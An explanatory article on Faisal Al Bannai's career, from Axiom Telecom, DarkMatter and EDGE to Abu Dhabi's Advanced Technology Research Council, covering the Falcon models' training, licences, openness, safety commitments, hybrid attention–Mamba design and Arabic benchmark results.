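# Faisal Al Bannai and Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council

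## Al Bannai's earlier companies and the founding of the council, 1997 to 2022

The Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), founded in May 2020, is the government body that sets research policy for Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest of the seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its first secretary general was Faisal Al Bannai, an Emirati entrepreneur who was then running EDGE, the emirate's state defence group. The council oversees the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the laboratory that builds the Falcon family of AI models.

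Abu Dhabi's research council matters to AI because it trains its own large models and shares them with outsiders. In 2023 the institute released Falcon for anyone to download, and one version led a public ranking of open models for two months, according to *Man on a Mission*, Thomas's profile of Al Bannai for the magazine Inc. Arabia.

A language model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size, and their learned values are called its weights. The weights are stored in an ordinary computer file. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 13 billion parameters takes up 26 gigabytes. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines and train it further. A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights, whether or not the developer also publishes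 the training data and code. It is fully open if the developer publishes all three, so that others can inspect what went into the model and try to rebuild it.

### Axiom Telecom and DarkMatter

Al Bannai founded Axiom Telecom in 1997 to distribute other manufacturers' mobile phones and accessories. Axiom became one of the largest distributors in the Gulf, a $2.5 billion business by Thomas's account.

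Al Bannai started his second company, the cybersecurity firm DarkMatter, in Abu Dhabi in late 2014 or 2015 (accounts differ). In early 2018 he invited foreign journalists to its offices. He put its revenue at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to the Reuters report *DarkMatter, a UAE cyber-security company, is recruiting from the West* (BusinessLIVE, 2018). About 80% of its work was for the UAE government and related bodies. It had 650 employees, some of them from the US National Security Agency and other Western intelligence services. DarkMatter made a secure phone called Katim, and one of its subsidiaries held a data contract with the Dubai police. Al Bannai suggested that the contract might, for example, let police pool hours of surveillance video to track anyone in the emirate (Gambrell, *UAE cyber firm DarkMatter slowly steps out of the shadows*, Associated Press, 2018).

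Activists already suspected that DarkMatter did more than defend networks. An Italian hacker had written in 2016 that a recruiter for the firm described plans for a vast domestic spying system. Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a group that investigates digital surveillance, told Gambrell that the company's government ties and its staff's backgrounds raised concerns. Al Bannai denied the hacker's story. He said DarkMatter took no part in offensive hacking and kept no stock of "zero-day" exploits, which are attacks on flaws still unknown to the software's maker. He told Reuters that the company provided the government with defensive tools only, and he called the relationship "a pure commercial transaction". He considered the use of surveillance technology an ethical question for the customers, most of them government agencies.

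Three of DarkMatter's managers later gave a different account under oath. In September 2021 Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, all former members of the US military, signed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, a settlement in which prosecutors suspend charges as long as the defendants follow its terms. The agreement refers to their employer only as "U.A.E. CO". The U.S. Department of State's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2023), from a parallel civil case, identifies the company as DarkMatter.

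According to the facts the three men accepted, the American firm CyberPoint had supplied the UAE government with cyber services under US export licences until the winter of 2015–16, when the government moved the contracts to DarkMatter. DarkMatter lacked the expertise to break into computers and acquired some by hiring CyberPoint's managers at higher pay. The managers kept working in the same building with the same terminals. CyberPoint had warned them that they would now need their own licences, but they did not apply for any.

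The new unit's main purpose was to gain unauthorised access to phones, computers and accounts for UAE government agencies, and it obtained data from thousands of targets around the world. In May 2016 DarkMatter paid a US company about $750,000 for an exploit that worked through a phone's messaging service. In October it paid a second US company more than $1.3 million for a stronger exploit, other tools and maintenance. The unit used these to build Karma and Karma 2, "zero-click" systems that break into a phone without its owner touching anything. Karma 2 succeeded in 90 to 95% of attempts until the phone's manufacturer updated its software in August 2017. The three men agreed to pay a total of $1.685 million and to cooperate with the FBI, according to the Reuters report *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI*, published by Fox Business.

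No trial tested these admissions, but the men made them under oath and agreed never to contradict them publicly. The conduct ran from January 2016 to November 2019, so if their sworn account is right, Al Bannai described the company's work incorrectly in his 2018 interviews. However, it was unclear where the company ended and the state began, because DarkMatter had seconded the managers to a government cyber unit while they kept their DarkMatter email addresses and benefits.

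The case does not settle whether Al Bannai knew. Prosecutors charged the three managers but not him. Baier's duties included advising DarkMatter executives, but the U.S. Department of State did not name those executives or describe what Baier told them.

Loujain Alhathloul, a Saudi women's rights activist, sued DarkMatter and the three men in a US federal court in Oregon in December 2021, and the case is still at an early stage. She alleges that they used Karma to take data from her iPhone, including while she was visiting the United States in late 2017. She also alleges that the hack contributed to her arrest in the UAE in March 2018, her transfer to Saudi Arabia and her torture there. The judge dismissed her first complaint in 2023 for lack of jurisdiction but let her amend it, according to EFF, a digital-rights group on her legal team.

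Immergut (2025), in *Opinion and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, allowed Alhathloul's amended hacking claims to proceed but dismissed a separate claim of persecution against the three men. A judge deciding such a motion assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a case, so the judge did not find that DarkMatter hacked Alhathloul. The defendants contest the court's jurisdiction, and in DarkMatter Group's *Defendants' Motion for Certification of Interlocutory Appeal and Stay Pending Appeal* (2025) they asked for permission to appeal immediately. Al Bannai is not a defendant in this case either.

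### EDGE

By November 2019 Al Bannai had left his post at DarkMatter. On 5 November Mohamed bin Zayed, then crown prince of Abu Dhabi and later president of the UAE, inaugurated EDGE, a group of state arms companies, with Al Bannai as chief executive and managing director. EDGE absorbed more than 25 entities, including subsidiaries of Emirates Defence Industries Company, Emirates Advanced Investments Group and Tawazun Holding. EDGE Group's *Mohamed bin Zayed Inaugurates EDGE* (2019) lists five divisions: platforms and systems, missiles and weapons, cyber defence, electronic warfare and intelligence, and trading and mission support. The group began with about 12,000 employees, and Al Bannai put its turnover at about $5 billion, as GBP reported.

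Al Bannai's job at EDGE was to combine many companies into one and speed it up. At the launch he spoke of disrupting "an antiquated military industry generally stifled by red tape" by bringing in technology from civilian business. He wanted the UAE to be able to arm itself and export advanced technology, and he spoke of building something to live on "after the last barrel of oil", Cranny-Evans reported in *UAE combines defence manufacturers into new Edge group* for the defence publisher Janes. EDGE reportedly won 20 export contracts in 2021, worth Dh1 billion (about $270 million), according to Gulf Business' *Faisal Al Bannai* (2022).

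In January 2022 Al Bannai moved from chief executive of EDGE Group to executive chairman of its board. Mansour AlMulla, previously chief investment officer of the Abu Dhabi state holding company ADQ, became managing director and chief executive. The company's notice described Al Bannai as remaining "at the helm".

### The founding law and the first priorities

Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed, then president of the UAE, created the council as ruler of Abu Dhabi through Law No. 14 of 2020. This was half a year after EDGE was founded, and Al Bannai was still EDGE's chief executive. The state news agency published an official summary of the law on 27 May. EDGE Group's *His Excellency Faisal Al Bannai Appointed as Secretary General* (2020) includes the summary, which describes the council as an independent legal entity affiliated to the Abu Dhabi Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet. The new council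 replaced the Abu Dhabi Research and Development Authority.

The council is "independent" in that it can sign contracts and hold property in its own name, but the government still oversees it. The chairman of the Executive Council appoints the board that supervises it, and the council reports on its work to the Executive Council, as The National's *UAE President establishes Advanced Technology Research Council* noted.

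The council proposes research policy for the emirate and decides which fields take priority, in line with the government's directives. It drafts the standards under which Abu Dhabi approves, supports and finances research contracts, and submits them to the Executive Council for approval. Its financial powers are broader. The council reviews grant requests from universities and individuals, pays out the grants, runs its own research programmes and supervises others that the government funds. It may also found or invest in companies and commercialise intellectual property from research it has contributed to. The council can therefore choose a field, fund the research and own a company that sells the result. The law defines advanced technology broadly enough to include artificial intelligence, space, energy, food and construction.

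Mohamed bin Zayed, as chairman of the Executive Council, named Al Bannai secretary general of the Advanced Technology Research Council in a separate decision, No. 13 of 2020, according to the Technology Innovation Institute. The appointment put him in charge of the emirate's research policy while he was also running a large defence manufacturer.

Three organisations carry out the council's work. ASPIRE manages research programmes and competitions, and looks for clients with a problem that new technology might solve. The institute does the applied research. VentureOne turns the results into products by licensing them to a company or setting up a new one. As Thomas described it in 2024, ASPIRE writes up a client's problem, the institute proposes a solution with a budget and a timetable, and ASPIRE then pays for the work and holds the researchers to agreed targets. The client may well become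 VentureOne's first customer.

The board first met later in 2020 under Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, a son of the crown prince. It approved seven research priorities, each with a dedicated centre: autonomous robotics, advanced materials, cryptography, digital security, directed energy, quantum computing and secure systems. Sharma reported in *Abu Dhabi's new Advanced Technology Research Council approves seven R&D priorities* that the council would propose more fields by the end of the year. Artificial intelligence was not on the first list, although the law had named it. Several of the seven, especially directed energy and secure systems, are close to the business of a defence group.

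Neither the summary of the law nor the report of the first meeting gives a budget. Gulf Business reported that the council had awarded Dh40 million (about $11 million) in research funding by 2022, but this figure does not show what the council spent on its own laboratories.

### Noor, the first large language model

The institute's early work on language models came from a unit that spanned its research centres. On 13 April 2022 the Technology Innovation Institute (2022) announced Noor, an Arabic language model with 10 billion parameters, and called it the largest of its kind in the world. The institute's partner on Noor was LightOn, a French company that specialises in very large models.

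A technical paper by staff of both organisations, *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues, 2022), describes a slightly different line-up of four models. The smallest has about 1.5 billion parameters and the largest 13 billion, and none has 10 billion. At either 10 or 13 billion, Noor was much larger than AraGPT, the best earlier model that generated text in Modern Standard Arabic, which had 1.5 billion. The larger size was meant to let Noor perform tasks it had not been specifically trained for, given only a plain instruction.

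Data was the harder part, since far less text exists online in Arabic than in English. The team assembled 150 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), much of it from 21 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Software removed duplicates, identified the language of each page and scored its quality with a small language model trained on Wikipedia. The team also added books, poetry, news articles and technical writing, according to the magazine Al Jundi.

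The computing bill follows from a standard rule of thumb, in which training takes about six operations for every parameter and every token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D = 6 × 13 billion × 150 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10²² operations

For the 13-billion-parameter model, that came to about 33,000 hours of work for a single Nvidia A100 chip, spread over many chips. The early experiments and the smallest model ran on MeluXina, a supercomputer in Luxembourg, and the three larger models ran on the project's own cluster. Lakim and colleagues estimated that the whole project used about 59 megawatt-hours of electricity. They based their estimate of staff energy use on six scientists working full time for six months. By 2022, the institute had a pipeline for cleaning web text in dozens of languages and access to its own training cluster.

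The paper left open whether outsiders would get the weights. Its carbon estimate excluded emissions from "a potential public release", but it included a rough estimate that 10,000 downloads of the largest model would move 260 terabytes of data.

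## The release of Falcon and the case for open weights, 2023 to 2024

In August 2022, four months after announcing Noor, the institute began writing software for a larger family of models called Falcon. Training started that December. The institute unveiled the project in March 2023, then released Falcon 7B and Falcon 40B in May and Falcon 180B in September. The number in each name is the model's parameter count in billions.

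### How the institute built Falcon

Noor was an Arabic model, but the institute trained Falcon, the model that made the UAE known in AI, mainly on English. Falcon 40B also handles German, Spanish and French, and has limited ability in seven other European languages, according to Microsoft's catalogue page, *tiiuae-falcon-40b*. The page does not list Arabic, the UAE's own language.

About 84% of the training text came from RefinedWeb, a collection that the institute made from the Common Crawl archive. The rest was books, online conversations, computer code and technical writing. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team cleaned the web pages. The software first blocked adult sites by web address, extracted the main text of each page and identified its language. For English, that left 48% of the documents. A set of rules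 then removed pages with repetitive text, unusual lengths or too many symbols, which left 23%. Removing near-identical documents and repeated passages cut the total to about 12%. Unlike Noor's team, the Falcon team avoided learned filters, except for language detection, because they can introduce bias.

Penedo and colleagues (2023) trained small models on different collections and found, in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, that well-filtered web text alone could match curated text. Many developers believed at the time that a strong model needed hand-picked sources such as books and research papers. In one such comparison by Almazrouei and colleagues, a model with 1 billion parameters averaged 59.8 on a set of language tasks after training on RefinedWeb, and 57.8 after training on The Pile, a popular curated collection. Because the web holds far more text than any curated collection,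 the institute could train larger models without repeating data.

Falcon 40B took two months to train on 1 trillion tokens, using 384 of Nvidia's A100 chips. For Falcon 180B the institute used 3.5 trillion tokens and up to 4,096 A100s, rented from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. To save money the team chose machines with relatively slow connections between chips, and wrote its own software to divide the work among them. The rule of thumb used for Noor gives the amount of computing:

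C ≈ 6 × N × D = 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations

That is more than 300 times the figure for the largest Noor model. Perrigo (2024) reported in a TIME feature on the UAE that the team had 25 people and that training cost several million dollars.

Falcon 40B topped the leaderboard for open models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, ahead of Meta's LLaMA. Almazrouei and colleagues, who developed Falcon, called Falcon 180B one of the three best language models in the world, alongside OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 Large, but they compared it with GPT-4 on only a limited set of tasks. There is better evidence that it led the open models, since it also topped Hugging Face's leaderboard. Falcon 180B took roughly 16 times as much computing to train as Falcon 40B but improved on it only modestly, scoring 70.3 against 67.1 on the team's own average of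 benchmark scores.

### Four sets of licence terms

On 25 May 2023 the council announced Falcon 40B as open source for research and commercial use, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi makes its Falcon 40B AI model open source* (2023). The terms of the first licence, TII (2023), *TII Falcon LLM License Version 1.0*, were narrower than that; researchers could use the model without charge, but anyone who expected to earn money from it had to apply for permission. The licence also covered any new model trained on Falcon's output.

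On 31 May TII dropped the royalty on Falcon 40B and moved the model to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the work. TII attributed the change to "global demand for inclusive access to AI" in *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023).

Falcon 180B came with new restrictions. TII's *Falcon 180B TII License* (2023) is an altered version of Apache 2.0. The model is free to use, but users must follow the institute's acceptable use policy. They also need a separate licence for "Hosting Use", which means running a shared copy of the model that customers can query or train further through an API. One user in the Hugging Face discussion *Falcon 40B license vs 180B* called the return to restrictive licensing "quite disappointing".

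The institute left out the hosting clause when it released Falcon 2 11B in May 2024 and Falcon Mamba 7B that August. In December 2024 it issued a general licence, also without the clause, for any model that carries the licence's notice (TII, *Terms and Conditions*, 2024). This licence appears to be the "Falcon LLM license" under which the institute released Falcon-H1 in 2025 and Falcon H1R in January 2026.

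The differences matter most to a cloud company that wants to run one copy of a Falcon model and charge many customers to use it.

| Terms | Models | May the company sell access to a shared copy? | Payment to the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First licence, May 2023 | Falcon 7B and 40B | Only with written permission | By default, 10% of the resulting revenue above $1 million a year |
| Apache 2.0, from 31 May 2023 | Falcon 7B and 40B | Yes | None |
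| Falcon 180B licence, September 2023 | Falcon 180B | Only under a separate licence | Set by the separate licence |
| Licences since May 2024 | Falcon 2 11B, Falcon Mamba 7B and later models | Yes, within the use policy | None |

Under the first terms, a host that earned $3 million in a year from Falcon would have owed 10% of $2 million, or $200,000. With Falcon 180B, the same company can avoid the hosting clause by renting machines to a customer who runs a private copy, or by selling a finished product that uses the model in the background. TII's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms both options.

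Alek Tarkowski argued in Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023) that the hosting clause was anti-competitive and broke the accepted standard for open source. Amazon had supplied the computers for training and was already offering Falcon 180B on its cloud, apparently free of the restriction. Tarkowski suggested that the clause might protect Amazon's position, but acknowledged that no details of the partnership were public.

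The current licence is much freer for businesses. The copyright licence is perpetual and irrevocable, but the institute may change the use policy at any time, and users must follow the latest version. Under TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024), users may not break the law, harm or exploit minors or other living beings, spread verifiably false information to harm others, or "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". The ban on disparagement could cover ordinary criticism. Anyone who distributes the model must include these rules in their own contracts, and public statements about a model built on Falcon must credit the institute.

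The institute's phone app has different terms, in force since November 2025. The institute owns whatever the app produces, and users may not use the app to train competing services. People who download the weights and run the model themselves have considerably more freedom than app users.

### How open is Falcon-H1?

The European Open Source AI Index, an academic project with Dutch public funding, checks models against 14 criteria. Its entry for Falcon-H1, a family the institute released in May 2025, covers the largest version, which has 34 billion parameters. OSAI Index's *Falcon* gave these findings as of September 2025:

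| Criterion | Finding |
|---|---|
| Training data of the base model | Described, but only a small sample published |
| Training data of the version for users | Described in the technical paper |
| Weights of the base model | Published |
| Weights of the version for users | Published |
| Training code | None found |
| Documentation of the code | None found |
| Hardware used | Described in the technical paper |
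| Preprint | Published |
| Peer-reviewed paper | None found |
| Model card (a summary of design, training and tests) | Comprehensive |
| Datasheet for the training data | None found |
| Packaged release | Earlier Falcon version only |
| API | None found |
| Licence | Not an open licence |

Based on these findings, Falcon-H1 is open-weight and well documented but not fully open, because the training code and most of the data are missing. The index's description of the base model's data comes from a page about the 2023 Falcon models, so it may not apply to Falcon-H1.

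"Open source" is therefore a loose description of most Falcon models. It fits Falcon 40B best, because that model has an Apache licence and the institute published a 600-billion-token extract of RefinedWeb, though it did not release most of the collection's 5 trillion tokens. The Department of Government Enablement (2023), an Abu Dhabi government body, used the term more freely in November 2023, when it called Falcon 180B open-source and "based on the Apache 2.0 license". Falcon 180B's licence does take its wording from Apache 2.0, but the institute's changes removed freedoms that Apache 2.0 guarantees.

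### Al Bannai's reasons for releasing the weights

Al Bannai explained the release of Falcon to Reuters in May 2023: "We wanted to contribute to the community, to accelerate the use of AI". By February 2024 millions of developers had downloaded Falcon, according to Middle East AI News' *Could Falcon become the Linux of AI?*, although a download does not show that anyone used the model.

Falcon 180B served this aim less well than the smaller models. Its weights take up 360 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and running it typically requires a server with eight A100 chips, whereas Falcon 7B runs on a laptop. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) points out that such a large model loses one of the main benefits of open release, the ability to run it on consumer hardware. People without a server would normally pay a host for access to a shared copy, but the institute's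 licence restricted this service, which worked against the wider use that Al Bannai wanted.

His second argument, as he told Thomas in 2024, was that "AI should not be controlled by the few". He wanted many people to collaborate on a common base model, and each company to build its own proprietary product on top. Harry Booth's profile of Al Bannai for TIME in September 2024 reports a similar view, that countries need an open alternative to "proprietary AI from the large players".

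Falcon gives its users another choice of model, and its open weights reduce one kind of dependence. A hospital or ministry that runs Falcon on its own machines keeps its data in-house, and no supplier can cut off access or raise the price, though it still needs the machines. The institute still relies on a few foreign firms for computing. It trained Falcon 180B on American chips in an American company's cloud. In May 2025 the institute and AI71, the council's company for selling Falcon products, announced a partnership to bring Falcon to AWS. In its announcement, Amazon said the three partners wanted to become "the go-to partner for governments" and others seeking AI systems.

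The idea of building the base model together has also been only partly realised. Outsiders can adapt the weights, but without the training code and data they can do little to improve the training process. Al Bannai did not intend to share everything. He told Booth that "the real jewel is in the private data", such as records held by hospitals and state-backed industries, which the UAE was willing to use to train proprietary models for governments and companies. Under this plan, the free model attracts users and partners, and the council's companies earn money from specialised versions.

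The argument that releasing Falcon would raise the UAE's standing has the most evidence behind it. Perrigo reported that Al Bannai thought the boost to the country's reputation would be enough of a return on the investment if Falcon was as good as the team believed. "We were not on the map", he said of the time before the release. Philipp Schmid, a researcher at Hugging Face with no stake in the council's success, agreed that the UAE had not been known for training models and that Falcon changed this almost overnight. Booth reported that Al Bannai also expected the release to attract talent, but gave no hiring figures to show whether it did.

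Reputation of this kind fades unless the models keep up, and Meta and the French company Mistral soon released strong open-weight models of their own. The memoranda of understanding that foreign governments signed after Falcon's release show that those governments were interested, but not that their offices went on to use Falcon. Serbia and the Brazilian state of São Paulo signed theirs in February 2024, and Booth lists Uzbekistan as well.

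### The safety objection

A developer that publishes weights cannot take them back, and anyone who has them can train away the model's safeguards. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, argued in 2023 that for some highly capable models these risks may outweigh the benefits of open release. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning how much a released model adds to what people can already do with closed models or a search engine. By that measure, a small model adds little risk when stronger ones are already available.

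The two positions are compatible for most Falcon models, which are small and were never close to the most capable. The reply is weakest for Falcon 180B. On its release it was by some measures the strongest model that anyone could download, so it extended what was freely available. It also had few safeguards for users to remove. Almazrouei and colleagues described only the first stage of training and left alignment, the later training that teaches a model to behave as intended, to future work. Size is also becoming a poorer guide to risk. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that, according to the institute, Falcon H1R, with 7 billion parameters, matches models two to seven times larger.

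Al Bannai did not address the objection in his interviews with Reuters in 2023 or with Booth and Thomas in 2024. When Reuters asked about privacy, he answered that the institute has no access to the data that people put into their own copies of Falcon. That benefits users, but it also leaves the institute with little means of detecting the harmful uses that its use policy forbids.

The institute has made one international promise on safety. On 21 May 2024 it was one of 16 organisations that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework for measuring the risks of its most advanced, or "frontier", models. The framework had to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable and explain how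 the signatory would stay below them. Each signatory also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds, which were due before the AI summit in France in early 2025.

The institute appears to have published no such framework by December 2026. Its use policy doesn't replace one, because the policy's four rules bind users and don't limit what the institute itself may build or release. The institute could argue that its recent models are too small to count as frontier models. That would be a reasonable reading of the commitments, but it fits poorly with the institute's decision to sign them eight months after releasing a model that its developers ranked among the world's top three.

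Najwa Aaraj, the institute's chief executive, said at the signing that it believed in trustworthy AI and was "committed to open source its large language models". She did not explain how the institute would apply a risk threshold to weights it had already released. A company that serves a closed model can withdraw it after discovering a danger, but the institute cannot recall released weights, so it can apply the commitments effectively only before release.

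### The Falcon Foundation

In February 2024, at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, Al Bannai announced the Falcon Foundation, a non-profit with $300 million to develop open-source AI. He said such initiatives would steer AI towards "greater transparency and accessibility", according to TechMoran's *UAE-based Technology Innovation Institute launches $300 million Falcon Foundation* (2024). The foundation was to bring together developers, universities and companies, give them a say in decisions, provide computing power for further work on Falcon and help adapt the models to particular industries.

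Middle East AI News compared the plan to the Linux Foundation, which supports the open-source operating system Linux on behalf of many companies. A neutral body can reassure businesses that no single owner will change the terms or abandon the software. The $300 million was also a large sum for the purpose, enough for dozens of training runs like Falcon 180B's if that model cost several million dollars to train.

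The foundation does not appear to have published accounts, a list of grants or the names of a governing board, so it is unclear how much of the $300 million it received or spent. Thomas wrote in October 2024 that AI71 "makes use of the Falcon Foundation", but did not specify any amounts or projects.

The licences are firmer evidence of who controls Falcon. After the foundation's launch, the institute issued three licences, in May, August and December 2024. All three define the institute as the body behind the models, and none mentions the foundation. The institute also kept the power to approve changes to the required credit line. The foundation has not taken over the role implied by the comparison with the Linux Foundation.

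## Smaller and Arabic Falcon models, late 2024 to 2026

After Falcon 180B, the institute turned to much smaller models. The largest, Falcon-H1 34B, has less than a fifth as many parameters. The institute also returned to Arabic, the language of Noor, after leaving it out of its main 2023 models.

| Release | Model | Parameters | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Falcon 3 | 1 to 10 billion | General text, code and mathematics |
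| May 2025 | Falcon Arabic | 7 billion | Standard Arabic and the major dialects |
| May 2025 | Falcon-H1 | 0.5 to 34 billion, in six versions | General use in 18 languages |
| January 2026 | Falcon-H1R | 7 billion | Step-by-step reasoning |
| January 2026 | Falcon-H1 Arabic | 3, 7 and 34 billion | Arabic chat and long documents |
| October 2026 | Falcon-Emirati | 7 billion | The Emirati dialect and culture |
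| October 2026 | Falcon ASR | 1.6 billion | Turning speech into text |

Two further models work with images. Falcon Perception came out in May 2026. Falcon OCR Arabic followed in October and extracts text, tables and formulas from pictures of documents.

When the institute launched Falcon-H1, Al Bannai explained the change by saying that leadership in AI was "not about scale for the sake of scale" but about making tools useful and usable, according to Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. Hakim Hacid, the institute's chief AI researcher, said in Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi's TII Launches Arabic Version of Its Falcon LLM* that he wanted models that run on "edge" devices such as phones and sensors, where data stays private and answers come quickly.

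The smaller models need less hardware. At two bytes per parameter, Falcon-H1 34B takes up 68 gigabytes and fits on a single large server chip, while Falcon 180B needed eight. The smallest Falcon-H1 takes up about 1 gigabyte, small enough for a phone. The institute's own results gave it another reason to stop building larger models, since Falcon 180B had improved only modestly on Falcon 40B despite its much higher cost.

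Robots also need compact models because they often have to carry their own computers. In September 2025 the institute and the American chipmaker Nvidia opened a joint laboratory in Abu Dhabi for AI models and robotics.

### How Falcon-H1 combines attention and Mamba

Most language models are transformers, which rely on a mechanism called attention. If a contract mentions "the supplier" on page 100 but the supplier's name appears only on page 1, attention lets the model retrieve the name.

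For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far and turns the matches into weights that add up to 1. It then averages the values using those weights:

output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₜvₜ

In the contract, the supplier's name gets a large weight and most other words get almost none. The model uses the old keys and values for every new token, so it keeps them all in memory. This store grows by the same amount with each token, and searching it takes longer as it grows.

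Mamba, a type of state-space model, keeps a running summary of fixed size instead, called the state. Each token changes the state in two ways: some of the old content fades, and some new content enters. In simplified form:

new state = a × old state + b × current token

The model computes a and b for each token, so it can keep a name and discard a filler word. It then computes its output from the state alone. Memory and computation per token stay the same however long the text is, but the fixed-size state cannot preserve every detail.

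The institute had already built Falcon Mamba 7B, which uses Mamba without attention, and in Falcon-H1 it combined the two mechanisms. Each block passes the same input through attention and Mamba in parallel, then joins the two outputs and blends them in a further step. Attention can recover exact details, while Mamba carries the general context efficiently.

Other developers combine the two kinds of mechanism in sequence. The Chinese company Alibaba alternates them in Qwen3.5, according to *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026). The 0.8-billion-parameter version has 18 layers with a fixed-size memory and six with full attention. TII's side-by-side design let it adjust the share of each mechanism within a block, and it found that a fairly small share of attention was enough.

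The technical paper *Falcon-H1R* (2026) gives the figures needed to calculate the memory. The model has 44 layers, and each layer stores keys and values for two attention heads (parallel copies of the mechanism), with 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number, each token adds:

2 (key and value) × 44 × 2 × 128 × 2 bytes = 45,056 bytes

The Mamba part has 24 heads per layer, each with a state of 128 × 256 numbers. At the same precision, it takes up a fixed amount:

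44 × 24 × 128 × 256 × 2 bytes ≈ 69 million bytes

Jais 2 8B, an Arabic model that uses only attention, is a useful comparison. It has 32 layers with 26 heads each (Jais Team, *Jais 2*, 2026), so each token adds 425,984 bytes to its key-value cache.

| Text length | Falcon-H1R, attention | Falcon-H1R, Mamba | Falcon-H1R, total | Jais 2 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens (about 6,000 words) | 0.37 GB | 0.07 GB | 0.44 GB | 3.5 GB |
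| 262,144 tokens (about 200,000 words) | 11.8 GB | 0.07 GB | 11.9 GB | 112 GB, in theory |

The last figure is theoretical because Jais 2 accepts at most 8,192 tokens. Falcon's memory use still grows with the length of the text, and at full length attention accounts for nearly all of that memory. The hybrid design slows this growth because the model needs few attention heads. Ordinary transformers can also save memory by sharing keys and values between heads, so the savings are not all due to Mamba.

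The saving matters most for a reasoning model such as Falcon-H1R, which may write tens of thousands of tokens before answering. In the institute's tests, the model produced 20 to 100% more text per second than Alibaba's Qwen3-8B when the outputs were long and the chips handled many requests at once. Falcon-H1 34B generated text up to eight times as fast as Qwen2.5-32B on very long inputs, but TII acknowledged that transformers were slightly faster on short ones.

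The institute changed its training methods as well. In 2023 it had valued web text partly because there was enough of it to avoid repeating data. For Falcon-H1, it found that it could train a model on the same high-quality material several times without harm. It also got better results by including difficult mathematics and long documents from the start than by saving them for the end of training.

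### Results in Arabic

Falcon 3 did not cover Arabic at first. The 7-billion-parameter version worked in English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, according to NVIDIA's *tiiuae / falcon3-7b-instruct*. The institute trained that version further to create Falcon Arabic. Boussaha, Alyafeai and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Adapting Falcon3-7B Language Model for Arabic* that they used only native data to capture the culture as well as the language.

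Falcon Arabic averaged 62.57 across seven Arabic tests before the institute trained it to follow instructions. AceGPT-v2-32B, a model more than four times its size, averaged 61.74. Middle East AI News' *Falcon 3 LLM series gets first Arabic model* noted that the institute supplied all the test data at launch because Falcon Arabic was not yet on the main public ranking.

Falcon-H1 Arabic followed in January 2026. The institute trained it on about 300 billion tokens, split almost equally between Arabic, English and other material, and added more text in Egyptian, Levantine, Gulf and Maghrebi dialects. TII's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026) recommends the 3-billion-parameter version for fast, simple tasks, the 7-billion version for everyday assistants and the 34-billion version for legal, medical and research documents. The two larger versions accept 256,000 tokens, eight times as many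 as Falcon Arabic.

The institute went on to claim that Falcon-H1 Arabic understood Arabic better than any other model. In TII's *UAE-built Arabic AI model outperforms systems twice its size*, it said the model ranked first on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, which averages seven tests of knowledge, grammar, safety and other skills. Singh, Garikipati and colleagues (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Arabic Language Modeling*, published a different picture in April:

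| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Arabic-DeepSeek-R1, by Singh and colleagues | 80.18 |
| GPT-5.1, by OpenAI | 77.87 |
| Arabic version of Qwen2.5-72B, first on the leaderboard | 75.86 |
| Falcon-H1 Arabic 34B | 74.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, by Meta | 74.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 without Arabic training | 73.62 |
| Jais 30B, an earlier Jais model | 65.43 |

The seventh model on the leaderboard had 75.49 and the ninth had 74.47, so Falcon's score would have placed it eighth or ninth. *UAE-Built Falcon-H1 Arabic Leads LLM Benchmarks* gives a slightly higher score, 75.36, which would not have changed that. The claim to first place did not hold in April, though stronger models may have joined the ranking after January. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, so the gap between Falcon and the best closed models has probably grown.

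The institute's more modest claim is better supported. Falcon-H1 Arabic scored within a point of the leaderboard's top model, which has more than twice as many parameters, and slightly above Llama 3.3 70B. However, this may not be independent confirmation. Singh and colleagues gave Falcon's seven scores to one decimal place and the other models' to two, which suggests they copied Falcon's scores from figures published elsewhere.

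The lead over Llama is also too small to mean much. In *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?*, AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2026) checked 14 sets of test questions for the institute. They discarded 436 questions, about 3%, from ArabicMMLU, one of the leaderboard's seven tests. Some had no correct option, and others referred to missing tables or contained unreadable text. Errors on that scale in one test could shift the seven-test average by 0.44 points, slightly more than Falcon's 0.43-point lead.

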